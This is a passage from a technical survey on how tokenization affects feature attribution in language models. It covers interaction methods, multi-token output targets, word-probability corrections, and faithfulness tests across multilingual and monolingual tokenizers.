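Here m records which words are present, k is a combination of words, and F(k) is that combination's coefficient. The exponent ⟨m,k⟩ counts how many words in the combination are present, so adding or removing one of them flips the sign. A text of n words has 2ⁿ combinations, but SPEX assumes that only a few have large coefficients. It chooses its masks with an error-correcting code so that it can find those few without checking the rest.

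According to Kang and colleagues, SPEX extends the search for interactions to about 1,000 features, while earlier interaction methods stopped at about 20. In one document of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. SPEX can fail if many combinations matter, and reading through the interactions can be slow.

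*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of model runs needed by using a regularity in these interactions. When a combination of several words has a large coefficient, the combinations formed by dropping one word usually do too. In samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, this held more than 80% of the time on average. ProxySPEX masks random sets of words, trains a group of decision trees to predict the model's outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. It needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for an equally accurate approximation.

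The table shows roughly how much compute it takes to explain one output for a text with 100 units. The figures for C-LIME and ProxySPEX come from applying the budgets in their experiments to a text of this length.

| Method | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Ablation | 101 |
| C-LIME, without first scoring sentences | 500–1,000 |
| ProxySPEX | 1,300–5,300 |
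| SPEX | 20,000 |

On average, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for masked texts about 15–25% more accurately than methods that give each feature one score. The main competitor was LASSO, a linear model that pushes small coefficients to zero. In the same experiments, SPEX matched LASSO only with large budgets. When Butler and colleagues removed the features each method ranked most influential, SPEX beat LASSO only on film reviews.

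An interaction method applied to word pieces could test whether the pieces of a word act together instead of assuming they do. Both papers use whole words or sentences as text features, so neither tests this. Using pieces would also increase the number of features and therefore the computation required.

### Tests of spans against tokens

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared scores for single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans in *A Unified Framework for Input Feature Attribution Analysis*. They used BERT and BART models to judge whether one sentence follows from another and to check claims against evidence. The two models, two tasks and three attribution techniques gave 12 settings. Each type of explanation could select the same number of distinct tokens.

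| Test | Settings in which each type did best |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Tokens 7, token pairs 5 |
| Sufficiency | Span pairs 7, tokens 3 |
| Helping a second model predict the first model's outputs | Span pairs 9 |

Removing the top tokens changed predictions most often, while keeping only the top spans preserved them most often. Spans include neighbouring words that the model may not need. These words waste part of the budget in a removal test, but they make the text more coherent when only the spans remain. Span pairs also raised the second model's F1, which combines precision and recall, by up to 7.9 points. On claim checking, however, they often did no better than randomly selected tokens for sufficiency.

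These results provide little evidence about grouping tokens before attribution, because Sun and colleagues combined the scores afterwards. They scored each span pair by averaging the scores of the token pairs inside it.

Scoring larger units can also make attribution methods seem to agree more. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, some methods highlighted "un" and others "##loading" in the same word. A word-level comparison would count these as the same choice. Across six methods, average agreement was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for short phrases, on a scale where 0.5 means no overlap. But when the researchers shuffled each method's scores, agreement with the originals was 0.56–0.60 for tokens and 0.64–0.69 for phrases. Most of the apparent gain therefore comes from phrases being easier to agree on by chance.

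### What piece scores can show

A single word score can hide which part of the word mattered. Suppose a tokenizer cuts "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", and a classifier produces these scores for "negative":

| Pieces present | Score for "negative" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "un" only | 0 |
| "happy" only | −1 |
| Both | 2 |

The word "unhappy" scores 2 as one unit. The Shapley values of its pieces are 1.5 for "un" and 0.5 for "happy", so the prefix accounts for most of the effect. Removing "un" leaves a different word, which is useful here because comparing "unhappy" with "happy" tests whether the classifier responds to the prefix. Jullum and colleagues warn that grouping can hide individual contributions of interest.

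Piece scores also help find tokenization errors. If a model treats "spending" as being about endings, a high score for the piece "ending" could reveal this, while the word score would only show that "spending" mattered. The developer could then check this explanation by testing other words that contain the same token.

However, the pieces don't always match meaningful parts of a word. For example, a high score for "desa" in "desagradable" can't show whether the model recognized the prefix "des-".

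Owen values can score both words and their pieces, since the scores of a word's pieces add up to the word's score as one unit. For a piece of a three-piece word, the exact formula has four times as many terms as the formula for the whole word. Scoring the pieces still requires running the model on incomplete words, so a developer could score pieces only for the few highest-scoring words, much as MExGen divides only the highest-scoring sentences.

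## Explaining an output word made of several tokens

Language models also write words in pieces. If a tokenizer cuts "spending" into "_sp" and "ending", the model writes the word in two predictions, and "_sp" is part of the input to the second. Gradient attribution differentiates a single number, so a developer who wants to know why the model wrote "spending" must first choose a number to represent that output.

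### Four possible targets

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each step of text generation as a separate classification over the vocabulary, with an input that grows by one token each time. Any attribution method for classifiers can therefore explain a single step. For a word with several tokens, the main options are:

- First token: explain the logit of the first token and ignore the rest.
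- Each token separately: produce one set of scores per token.
- Average: take the mean of those sets. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) does this for whole responses, using the logit of each generated token.
- Whole word: explain the log-probability of the complete sequence of pieces.

The whole-word target comes from the chain rule of probability. Let c be the context and s₁ to sₖ the pieces of the word. The probability of the sequence is

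p(s₁, …, sₖ | c) = p(s₁ | c) · p(s₂ | c, s₁) · … · p(sₖ | c, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. For the embedding of prompt token i, this gives

∇ᵢ log p(s₁, …, sₖ | c) = Σⱼ ∇ᵢ log p(sⱼ | c, s₁, …, sⱼ₋₁)

One backward pass from the sum of the output tokens' log-probabilities gives the gradient for the whole word. Gradient × input scores computed for each output token also add up to the whole-word score. Gradient norms generally don't, because the gradients for different output tokens can partly cancel when added.

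Miglani and colleagues explain that Captum uses this sum when the user supplies a target text. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* uses it for spans of several tokens, and *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses it for whole responses. *DeltaTrace* (2026) divides the change in a fixed response's score among the masked prompt tokens, so completeness can hold for long outputs too.

Log-probabilities also give less weight to tokens that the model could hardly have avoided. If a token has logit z and probability p, the gradient of its log-probability is

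∇ log p = (1 − p)(∇z − average ∇z of the other tokens)

where the average weights the other tokens by their probabilities. The factor 1 − p is 0.80 for a token with a probability of 0.20, but only 0.05 for one with a probability of 0.95. An average of logit gradients has no such factor, so a nearly certain final piece can count as much as an uncertain first one.

### A word in two pieces

Suppose a model continues "The new budget limits public" with "spending", which is split into the tokens "_sp" and "ending". The first token is uncertain, because "services" or "debt" would also fit, but "ending" is almost certain after "_sp". The table gives invented values for the full prompt and for two prompts, each with one word masked.

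| Prompt | Logit of "_sp" | p("_sp") | p("ending" after "_sp") | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5.0 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.190 |
| "budget" masked | 4.0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| "public" masked | 5.3 | 0.16 | 0.855 | 0.137 |

Masking makes the arithmetic easy to check, and changes in log-probability add up as gradients do. Each score below is how much the target falls when a mask replaces the word.

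| Target | "budget" | "public" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the first token | 1.00 | −0.30 |
| Log-probability of the first token | 1.39 | 0.22 |
| Log-probability of the second token | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Average of the two log-probabilities | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Log-probability of the whole word | 1.44 | 0.33 |

Using the logit of "_sp" as the target gives "public" a negative score, even though the word makes "_sp" more likely. Masking "public" raises the logit of "_sp" but raises the logits of competing tokens more. The two prompt words rank in the opposite order for the second token, although neither affects it much.

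The average is half the whole-word score, so it ranks the prompt words identically. But rescaling the scores before averaging changes their proportions, because it gives the almost inevitable "ending" as much influence as the choice of "_sp". If the two prompt words' scores must add up to 1 for each output token, the averages are 0.60 for "budget" and 0.40 for "public", compared with 0.81 and 0.19 for their shares of the combined whole-word scores.

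### When earlier pieces take the credit

The piece "_sp" can receive a score too, because it is an input to the second prediction. If masking it lowers the probability of "ending" from 0.95 to 0.01, its score is 4.55, compared with 0.05 for "budget". That correctly explains why the model wrote "ending" after "_sp", but not why it wrote "spending", because "_sp" is part of that word.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, calls confusing these two questions the "self-attribution fallacy". In an example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words before "noir" help predict it, but a reader who asks where its meaning came from would expect the answer "black".

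Nguyen measured the effect with integrated gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, using 120 questions and answers of up to 16 tokens. The model's own earlier output received 29% of the total absolute score, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the start-of-text token. The 29% includes both earlier pieces of the same word and earlier words, so the share that goes to pieces within a word could be larger or smaller.

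The whole-word target avoids the problem within a word if the pieces stay fixed and only prompt tokens receive scores. The first term of the sum includes the effect of "budget" on the choice of "_sp", so that effect still counts when "_sp" receives no score. For gradient × input, the developer can discard the pieces' scores. Integrated gradients also requires a baseline that contains the pieces' actual embeddings, because otherwise those embeddings change along the path.

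In Nguyen's results, holding the earlier output fixed removed the output's own scores and also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The rank correlation between the two prompt rankings was 0.63, and on average they shared 56% of their top five tokens.

Words that the model generated earlier are harder to handle. If the model had written "budget" itself, the developer might want to know which part of the prompt led to it. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes FlashTrace, a method that takes the score these intermediate tokens receive and traces it further back for a limited number of steps. This extra tracing isn't needed for two pieces of the same word if both are in the target.

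### Pieces that begin a longer word

Multiplying the probabilities of a word's pieces can overstate the probability of the word. A tokenizer that flags only the beginnings of words uses "_mark" both for "mark" and for the start of "marker". The probability of "_mark" therefore includes the probabilities of "marker", "marked" and every other word that starts with the same piece.

Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive a correction. Let B be the set of tokens that begin a new word, together with the end-of-text token. If s₁ to sₖ are the pieces of word w, then

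p(w | c) = p(s₁, …, sₖ | c) × [Σ over b in B p(b | c, s₁, …, sₖ)] / [Σ over b in B p(b | c)]

The numerator of the fraction is the probability that the word ends after its last piece. The denominator is the probability that a new word begins after the context. The last word of the context could have continued, so dividing by this probability restricts the calculation to the cases where it didn't.

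For example, suppose the token "_mark" has a probability of 0.10 after "She saw the". If the probability that a new word begins is 0.60 after "_mark" and 0.98 after "the", the probability of the word "mark" is 0.10 × 0.60 / 0.98, or about 0.061. The uncorrected value of 0.10 is more than 60% too high.

The correction doesn't require running the model again. For attribution, it adds the logarithm of the numerator to the target and subtracts the logarithm of the denominator, so the gradients of these terms are also added to the sum. A prompt word can then get credit for making the output word end where it does.

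Tokenizers that mark the ends of words usually don't need the correction, because the last piece already shows that the word is complete. Some of these tokenizers omit the mark at the end of a text or before punctuation, and these cases need a different adjustment. The set B depends on what counts as a word. If punctuation ends a word, B must include punctuation tokens, or the formula will wrongly treat "mark" followed by a comma as an incomplete word.

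The formula assumes that the model gives no probability to other ways of splitting the word. Real models give them some probability, so an exact calculation would add up the probabilities of all possible splits.

Pimentel and Meister tested the correction on studies that use word probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia models to predict reading times. It slightly improved the predictions across four English datasets. The improvement was significant for only a few individual models but consistent across all models combined, and the studies' conclusions didn't change. These experiments measure the effect on word probabilities, which may differ from the effect on attribution scores.

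### Comparing words with different numbers of tokens

Some explanations are meant to show why a model chose one word instead of another. Yin and Neubig give the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary explanation tends to highlight "from", the token just before the prediction. An explanation of the difference between the outputs for "barking" and "crying" highlights "dog".

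Their formulas compare one token with another. This works for "is" and "are", but some of the alternatives in their analysis are fragments such as "doesn" and "isn". For longer words, the chosen word and the alternative may also have different numbers of tokens, so there is no natural way to pair their tokens.

*The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem for models that translate speech into text by comparing corrected whole-word probabilities. The English word "student" doesn't specify gender, but an Italian translation usually has to use either the masculine "studente" or the feminine "studentessa". The tokenizer keeps "studente" as one token, "_studente", but splits "studentessa" into "_studente" and "ssa".

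Explaining only the first token would give every part of the input a score of zero here, because both words begin with "_studente". In one sentence, the uncorrected product gave "studentessa" a probability of 0.899 and "studente" 0.908, although the model had chosen "studentessa". Two different words can't both be that likely in the same position. The product for "studentessa" also can't exceed the probability of its first token, so "studente" would score higher even if "ssa" were almost certain to follow. The correction reduced the probability of "studente" to 0.004.

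To find which parts of a recording affect the choice, Conti and colleagues mask random parts and run the model again, with 20,000 masks per recording. Their score for each mask is

p(t) / (p(t) + p(f)) − p′(t) / (p′(t) + p′(f))

where t is the chosen word, f is the alternative, and p′ is the probability after masking. They average this over the masks to score each part of the recording.

They also tried taking the k-th root of the product for a word with k pieces, which is equivalent to averaging the log-probabilities. Averaging is harmless when explaining one word, but it can change the result of a comparison. For example, the product for "spending" is 0.19, which is lower than a one-token alternative's probability of 0.30, but the square root of 0.19 is 0.44, which is higher.

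The main test measured how often the model switched to the other gender after the highest-scoring parts of the recording were removed, counting only cases where it still produced one of the two words. The corrected probability and the simple product did not differ significantly on this measure for French, Spanish or Italian (p-values from 0.605 to 0.998). The root did significantly worse than both for French.

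The correction may have had little effect because it rarely changed which of the two words had the higher probability. Conti and colleagues found fewer than ten cases where the simple product was higher for the word that the model hadn't chosen, while the French test alone covered 975 terms. Even in these cases, the uncorrected score can identify the right audio. For "studentessa" and "studente", the first fraction in the score reduces to q / (1 + q), where q is the probability of "ssa" after "_studente". This fraction can't exceed ½, but it falls when masking makes "ssa" less likely.

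The formula for comparing the words mattered much more. The usual alternative to using fractions subtracts the fall in p(f) from the fall in p(t), so p(t) dominates the result if the chosen word is far more likely than the other word. For French, the scores from subtraction had a correlation of 0.93 with scores that ignored the other word, while the scores from the fractions had a correlation of 0.33.

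### Explaining only the first piece

*Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* uses the first token of the word as the target. The study scores the ten preceding words for their effect on the next word of a story, then uses the scores to predict the brain activity of people who listened to the story. The target token comes from the word the participants heard, even if the model would have predicted a different one.

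The first piece can represent the word poorly. A score for "_sp" also applies to every other word that begins with "_sp", so it can't show what made "spending" more likely than those words. With Llama 2 and Phi-2, the first piece sometimes decodes to an empty string because of the space before the word. In those cases, the study uses the second piece, because a score for the empty piece would reveal little about which word followed.

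The target also differs between attribution methods. The study uses the logit for gradient norms, gradient × input and integrated gradients, but the probability for erasure, which removes or masks words. Gradient norms and gradient × input predicted brain activity better than erasure did, and the different targets could account for some of that gap. The targets can't explain why those two methods did better than integrated gradients, which also used the logit.

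### How much the target changes the scores

Changing the target can alter the scores substantially, even for a single token. Nguyen compared how integrated gradients ranked the prompt tokens for three versions of the same output.

| Targets compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

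The last result depends on the attribution method. Gradient × input would rank the tokens identically for both targets because the two gradients, like those of a classifier's logits and probabilities, differ only by a factor that varies along the path but is the same for every token.

Numerical error may also have contributed to the disagreement. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many "expert" blocks, and the selection can change abruptly along the path. In a separate test on 60 of the questions, the median completeness error was still 47% with 200 points. The rankings did contain some information, however. For 91% of the output tokens, the token's score fell faster when Nguyen removed the highest-scoring tokens first than when the order was random.

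None of these experiments compares the first piece with the whole word on the same prompts, so the size of that effect is unknown. The difference should be small when the first piece almost determines the rest, as "_sp" does in the invented example, and large when several plausible words share a first piece. A developer can measure the difference in a particular case by computing gradients for both targets, which takes one forward pass and two backward passes.

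## How the choice of tokenizer changes attributions and their tests

If an attribution method gives different results for two models that split words differently, as Spanish BERT and multilingual BERT split "desagradable", the tokenizers could be responsible in three ways:

- Different models: a model trained on different tokens learns a different function, so there is a different computation to explain.
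- Smaller units: both models may use the word in the same way, but the method divides its score among more tokens.
- Token-based tests: most faithfulness tests remove or keep a fixed share of the tokens, and the same share can cover different amounts of text.

Faithfulness scores do differ between models with different tokenizers, but the available experiments can't show how much each of these causes contributes.

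### Models trained on different tokens

A model that had learned the exact probabilities of a language would give "hello" the same probability whether its tokenizer kept the word whole or split it into "he" and "llo". Lesci, Meister and colleagues prove this in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) and call the difference that appears in real models "tokenisation bias".

An untrained model is biased toward words with fewer tokens. If it gives each of 32,000 tokens the same probability, a one-token word has a probability of 1/32,000 and a two-token word has the square of that. The one-token word is therefore 32,000 times as likely, a difference of 10.4 in natural log-probability. Training removes most but not all of this difference.

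The effect of splitting a word is difficult to measure because tokenizers keep common words whole, so comparing whole words with split words would mostly measure how common they are. But byte-pair encoding and WordPiece build their vocabularies one token at a time and stop at an arbitrary size. With a limit of 32,000, the 31,990th token is included but the 32,010th isn't, although the two are probably about equally common. Lesci and colleagues therefore compare a model's predictions for tokens just before and just after the limit, a method that economists call regression discontinuity.

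In models with fewer than 100 million parameters, being a single token raised a word's log-probability by as much as 2.88 with byte-pair encoding and 2.51 with WordPiece. An increase of 2.88 made the word about 17 times as likely. In models with 850 million parameters, the increase was about 1, which made the word 2.7 times as likely.

This matters for attribution because developers often explain the log-probability of an output word. A method that satisfies completeness divides up the change in that log-probability, so a different tokenizer changes the total. However, the study measures only how well a model predicts a word, not how splitting a word in the prompt affects the model's use of it.

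### Cutting the same word differently

One way to study the input side is to give a single model the same text split into different tokens, as in Kudo's versions of "Hello World". The weights stay fixed, so any change in the output must come from the segmentation. But most models are trained on only one segmentation of each word, so an unusual segmentation is also an unfamiliar input. Lesci and colleagues reject the comparison for this reason. Translation models trained with Kudo's subword regularization would suit it better, because their training data include several segmentations of the same text.

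Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting subword tokenization*, changed how words were segmented by changing their spelling. They studied English words with a negative prefix or suffix, such as "unintended" and "effortless". Tokenizers often fail to isolate these affixes. BERT's tokenizer splits "anticlinal" into "anti", "clin" and "al", RoBERTa's splits it into "antic", "l" and "inal", and Llama 2's splits it into "ant", "ic", "l" and "inal".

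The researchers asked three models whether each word in a list contained negation, then added a hyphen after the prefix or before the suffix, as in "un-intended", and asked again. The table covers only the words that contain negation.

| Model | Affix is a token | Correct answers | Affix is a token, with hyphen | Correct answers, with hyphen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67% | 89% | 93% | 92% |
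| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 77% | 98% | 96% |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 75% | 86% | 97% | 95% |

All three models did better when the affix was a separate token. But the hyphen also shows the model where the affix ends, so the gain doesn't come from the segmentation alone. The models are unlikely to have answered "yes" to any hyphenated word, since they almost never mistook invented words such as "auto-roagly" for negations.

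Models can also learn to recognize badly split words. After training on part of the list, BERT recognized 94% of the negated words in the rest, although its tokenizer isolates only 52% of the affixes. ALBERT, whose tokenizer isolates 74%, recognized 93%.

In a few cases, the segmentation did appear to mislead a model. Truong and colleagues collected 330 words that contain no negation but begin or end with a token identical to a negative affix. Flan-T5 answered correctly for 96% of them. Most of its errors were on words such as "unidirectional", whose first token is "un". A high attribution score for "un" would be faithful in these cases and help a developer find the cause of the error.

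### The same credit over more tokens

Splitting a word can change the ranking of tokens even if the word's total effect stays the same. Suppose "desagradable" contributes 0.6 to the output and the next most important word contributes 0.25. As a single token, "desagradable" ranks first, but if the tokenizer splits it into three tokens that contribute 0.2 each, the other word ranks first.

This applies to methods that divide a fixed total, including attention weights and methods with completeness. Gradient norms don't divide a total, so each piece of a split word can have as large a norm as the whole word would. The choice of tokenizer can therefore affect two attribution methods differently on the same model.

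Hong and colleagues acknowledge that DePass scores can spread across the pieces of a word. They argue that the scores still identify the important tokens, and that a high score for one piece may show which part of a name triggers the model's memory of the whole name.

*The Query Channel* (2026) raises a different problem for methods that mask parts of the input and rerun the model. It argues that cutting text too finely may make reliable token scores impossible to recover, much as dividing an image into too many regions does. Its example is TokenSHAP, which estimates the importance of tokens in a prompt. The argument makes sense because TokenSHAP has more scores to estimate from the same number of runs when a prompt has 30 tokens instead of 22. However, the argument rests on an analogy with images rather than a measurement on text.

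Zhao and Aletras found that the top-ranked tokens in multilingual models more often included pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions and articles, while those in monolingual models were more often nouns and adjectives. They suspect that monolingual models are more specialized for their language, but dispersed scores might also explain the difference. Multilingual tokenizers probably split nouns and adjectives more often than short function words. If the pieces share a noun's score, an article can rank above them without becoming more important to the model.

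### Token budgets in faithfulness tests

A 20-word sentence has 22 tokens at a fertility of 1.1 tokens per word and 30 at a fertility of 1.5, so the top 10% is two tokens in the first case and three in the second. The three tokens can cover less text than the two if the two are whole words and the three are pieces of a single word, such as "desa", "##grada" and "##ble". If only one of these pieces ranks in the top three, removing the top three leaves the rest of the word in the text, and the model may still recognize it.

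Rounding adds to the problem in short texts. If the software rounds down, the top 10% of a 19-token sentence is one token and the top 10% of a 21-token sentence is two. A tokenizer that splits the same sentence into two more tokens would double the number of tokens removed.

Zhao and Aletras divide each result by the result for random scores, which might seem to correct for these differences. It doesn't fully do so, because random scores are also affected by how words are split. Suppose that "desagradable" alone determines a prediction and that the attribution method ranks its tokens first. The test removes the word completely in both models, so comprehensiveness is the same. The chance that random scores have the same effect depends on the tokenizer and on how the model handles incomplete words:

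| Tokens in the word | What removes its effect | Chance with random scores | Method's result divided by random |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 22 | Removing the token | 9.1% | 11 |
| Three of 30 | Removing any piece | 28% | 3.6 |
| Three of 30 | Removing all three pieces | 0.02% | 4,060 |

The attribution is perfect in all three cases, but the final result ranges from 3.6 to 4,060. Real sentences usually contain several words that affect the prediction, so published values are much closer to 1. But the example shows that a lower value for a model with higher fertility doesn't necessarily mean its attributions are less faithful.

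A test could avoid this by removing whole words and setting the limit in words or characters. In their survey of human readers, Zafar and colleagues similarly merged pieces such as "ai", "##lm" and "##ents" into "ailments" before highlighting words, and cut highlighted sentences short where necessary so that no more than 10% of a text was coloured.

### Multilingual against monolingual models

Zhao and Aletras ran the largest comparison of faithfulness across tokenizers. They covered three tasks in each of five languages: English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. The tasks included sentiment analysis, topic classification and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each language, they compared multilingual BERT with a monolingual BERT, and XLM-R with a monolingual RoBERTa. The models in each pair had similar accuracy, differing on average by at most 3.1 percentage points.

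They tested five attribution methods:

- attention weights from the last layer
- attention weights multiplied by their gradients
- gradient × input
- integrated gradients with a baseline of zero vectors
- DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a baseline, here also zero vectors

The two pairs gave opposite results. On average, comprehensiveness was 0.226 lower and sufficiency 0.100 lower for XLM-R than for the monolingual RoBERTa models. For multilingual BERT, comprehensiveness was 0.100 higher and sufficiency 0.072 higher than for the monolingual BERT models. Training on many languages therefore doesn't by itself make attributions less faithful. Only integrated gradients showed statistically significant differences on both measures in both pairs.

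The largest difference was in French, where comprehensiveness averaged 1.510 for RoBERTa and 1.055, barely above chance, for XLM-R.

Zhao and Aletras suggest that tokenizers may explain why the pairs disagree. XLM-R splits 26.1% of the English words in their data, while English RoBERTa splits 7.6%. The two BERT tokenizers are much more alike. In the table, each difference is the multilingual model's value minus the monolingual model's.

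| Pair | Language | Fertility | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | English | +0.064 | +0.078 | +0.079 |
| BERT | Spanish | +0.086 | +0.123 | +0.168 |
| BERT | French | +0.005 | +0.083 | +0.202 |
| BERT | Hindi | +0.358 | +0.039 | −0.080 |
| RoBERTa | English | +0.195 | −0.143 | −0.378 |
| RoBERTa | Spanish | +0.119 | −0.153 | −0.121 |
| RoBERTa | French | +0.186 | −0.193 | −0.455 |
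| RoBERTa | Hindi | −2.148 | −0.009 | −0.018 |

The paper reports a correlation of −0.91 between the difference in fertility and the difference in comprehensiveness, based on the six comparisons in English, Spanish and French. Its table swaps the labels of the two pairs, and one sentence wrongly says that attributions are more faithful for multilingual models when the fertility difference exceeds 0.1; the appendix confirms the opposite. The reported correlation uses faithfulness results from XLM-R large, a bigger version of the model. The results for the standard version, shown here, give −0.94.

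Six points are too few to support a strong conclusion, especially because they form two groups. All three BERT comparisons have small fertility differences and higher faithfulness for the multilingual model, while all three RoBERTa comparisons have large differences and lower faithfulness for the multilingual model. Anything else that distinguishes the two groups could produce the same correlation.

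Hindi doesn't fit the pattern, because Hindi RoBERTa averages 3.67 tokens per word and XLM-R only 1.52, yet their faithfulness is almost the same. Including both Hindi comparisons weakens the correlation in the table from −0.94 to −0.17. Zhao and Aletras left Hindi out because the faithfulness differences there were small, but omitting cases for that reason makes a relationship look stronger than it is. They also left out Chinese, which is written without spaces between words.

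Model size is another possible explanation. XLM-R has more than twice as many parameters as each of the monolingual RoBERTa models, while multilingual BERT is only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as large as its monolingual counterparts. Replacing XLM-R with XLM-R large, which uses the same tokenizer, increased the average shortfall in sufficiency from 0.100 to 0.186 but slightly reduced the shortfall in comprehensiveness, from 0.226 to 0.197. In English, BERT-large mostly scored lower than BERT-base on both measures. Size alone can therefore affect the results, but it doesn't consistently explain the difference in comprehensiveness.

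The difference between models also depends on how many tokens the test keeps. At a cut-off of 10%, sufficiency was 0.106 higher on average for multilingual BERT than for the monolingual models (p = 0.008). At 50%, the advantage was only 0.030 and not significant (p = 0.082). This may be partly because the 10% cut-off keeps so few tokens in a short sentence that one piece more or less can matter. But any two methods are also harder to distinguish when the test keeps half the text.

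### Giving XLM-R a French tokenizer

Zhao and Aletras tried to separate the tokenizer's effect from that of the rest of the model in French, where they had found the largest difference. They replaced XLM-R's tokenizer with French RoBERTa's. XLM-R already had embeddings for some of the French tokens, and the FOCUS method built the missing ones as weighted averages of existing embeddings. They also tested a RoBERTa model adapted from English to French, with the same French tokenizer. The table shows comprehensiveness relative to random scores.

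| Model | Attention | Attention with gradients | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French RoBERTa | 1.573 | 1.567 | 1.267 | 1.667 | 1.476 |
| English RoBERTa, French tokenizer | 1.305 | 1.317 | 1.321 | 1.474 | 1.309 |
| XLM-R, French tokenizer | 1.394 | 1.401 | 1.266 | 1.435 | 1.353 |
| XLM-R | 1.087 | 1.085 | 1.035 | 1.069 | 1.001 |

For integrated gradients, the new tokenizer raised XLM-R's comprehensiveness from 1.069 to 1.435, closing 61% of the gap to French RoBERTa. For gradient × input, it closed the whole gap. On average across the five methods, it closed about 69% of the gap in comprehensiveness and 73% in sufficiency.

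This is much stronger evidence than the correlation because most of XLM-R stayed the same, so the size of its layers can't explain the improvement. But the swap replaced the embeddings as well as the tokenizer, and all five methods depend on the embeddings directly or indirectly. Averaging vectors also tends to make them shorter, which can affect gradient scores. A useful control would rebuild XLM-R's own embeddings by the same averaging while keeping its tokenizer. If comprehensiveness stayed near 1.07, the new embeddings alone would be unlikely to explain the improvement.

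The swap also changed the test. XLM-R averages 1.531 tokens per French word with its own tokenizer and 1.345 with French RoBERTa's. After the swap, both models split the text into the same tokens, so the top 10% covers the same number of tokens in each. The improvement could mean that the adapted model's attributions are more faithful, that its scores are less dispersed, or that the test now removes more complete words. Removing whole words in all four models would help distinguish these explanations.

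### Almost no gap in the soft tests

Zhao and Aletras also used soft versions of both measures, which have no cut-off and instead keep or remove parts of each token's embedding according to its attribution score. With these versions, the differences between multilingual and monolingual models almost disappear. Averaged over tasks and methods, more than half of the 20 differences are below 0.01, and the largest is 0.051, for sufficiency in Chinese. In the French experiment, integrated gradients has a soft comprehensiveness of 1.102 on French RoBERTa and 1.101 on the original XLM-R.

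If the soft tests are reliable, the gaps in the ordinary tests come mostly from the cut-offs, and the attributions are about equally faithful. Zhao and Aletras suggest that soft tests may be less sensitive to tokenization because they use every token's score.

However, soft comprehensiveness hardly differs between methods or models. All 20 values in the French experiment lie between 1.087 and 1.102, while ordinary comprehensiveness ranges from 1.001 to 1.667. The soft averages depend almost entirely on the language: about 1.20 for all four English models, 1.10 for the French ones and 1.00 for the Chinese ones. Because the measure gives nearly the same result for every method, it would also fail to show a real effect of the tokenizer.

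Soft tests can depend on the tokenizer too. In the version that Huang and Chan analyse, the expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the scores. If the scores add up to 1, the sufficiency test keeps one token on average, whether the sentence has 22 tokens or 30. That token is usually a whole word when the tokenizer's fertility is low, and more often a fragment when it is high. Their correction for methods with high scores still counts tokens rather than words, so it doesn't make results comparable across tokenizers.

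### Attributions to prefixes and suffixes

A tokenizer that cuts words into meaningful parts could make token scores easier to interpret. Truong and colleagues applied integrated gradients to Flan-T5-xxl as it classified the sentiment of single words, and found high scores for negative affixes. They conclude that these affixes can turn a neutral or positive root into a negative word. But they used Inseq, and if they kept its default unsigned scores, a high score shows that the affix mattered without showing whether it pushed the model towards "negative".

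When the model judged whether a word contained negation, they found no clear pattern in the scores. They also looked at examples where the tokenizer had isolated the affix, merged it with other letters or broken it up. They concluded that the model could combine the relevant pieces in all three cases, which agrees with its generally high accuracy. But these are selected examples, and a single tokenizer segments each word in only one way, so comparing segmentations also means comparing different words.

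Turkish offers a stronger contrast because its words can contain long chains of suffixes. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (Altinok, 2026) compares character, whole-word and morphology-aware tokens. Morphology-aware tokens follow the boundaries of stems and suffixes, so "gittim" ("I went") becomes "git", "##ti" and "##m".

In a sentiment model with whole-word tokens, the highest scores went to phrases such as "memnun etmedi" ("did not please"). The negation is the "me" inside "etmedi", but the whole word is one token, so "me" has no separate score. In the model with morphology-aware tokens, negation suffixes received high scores. In part-of-speech prediction, endings that mark number, case and tense usually scored higher than the stems.

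Whole-word tokens create a further problem when the vocabulary leaves words out. Altinok shows examples with a vocabulary that covers 80% of the words in the training text and replaces the rest with one "unknown" token, so all the missing words have the same embedding. A highlighting tool can display the original word, but the score can't reflect anything specific to that word, because the model never received it.

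These models also performed very differently at finding names and dates, with F1 scores of about 0.70 for characters, 0.50 for whole words and 0.75 for morphology-aware tokens. Their attributions explain models that had learned different things, so a clearer highlight doesn't mean that the attribution method was more faithful. Altinok shows only individual heatmaps and doesn't report a faithfulness test for them. All three models used a BiLSTM, a network that processes text in both directions, so the results may not apply to transformers.

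### Comparing word scores directly

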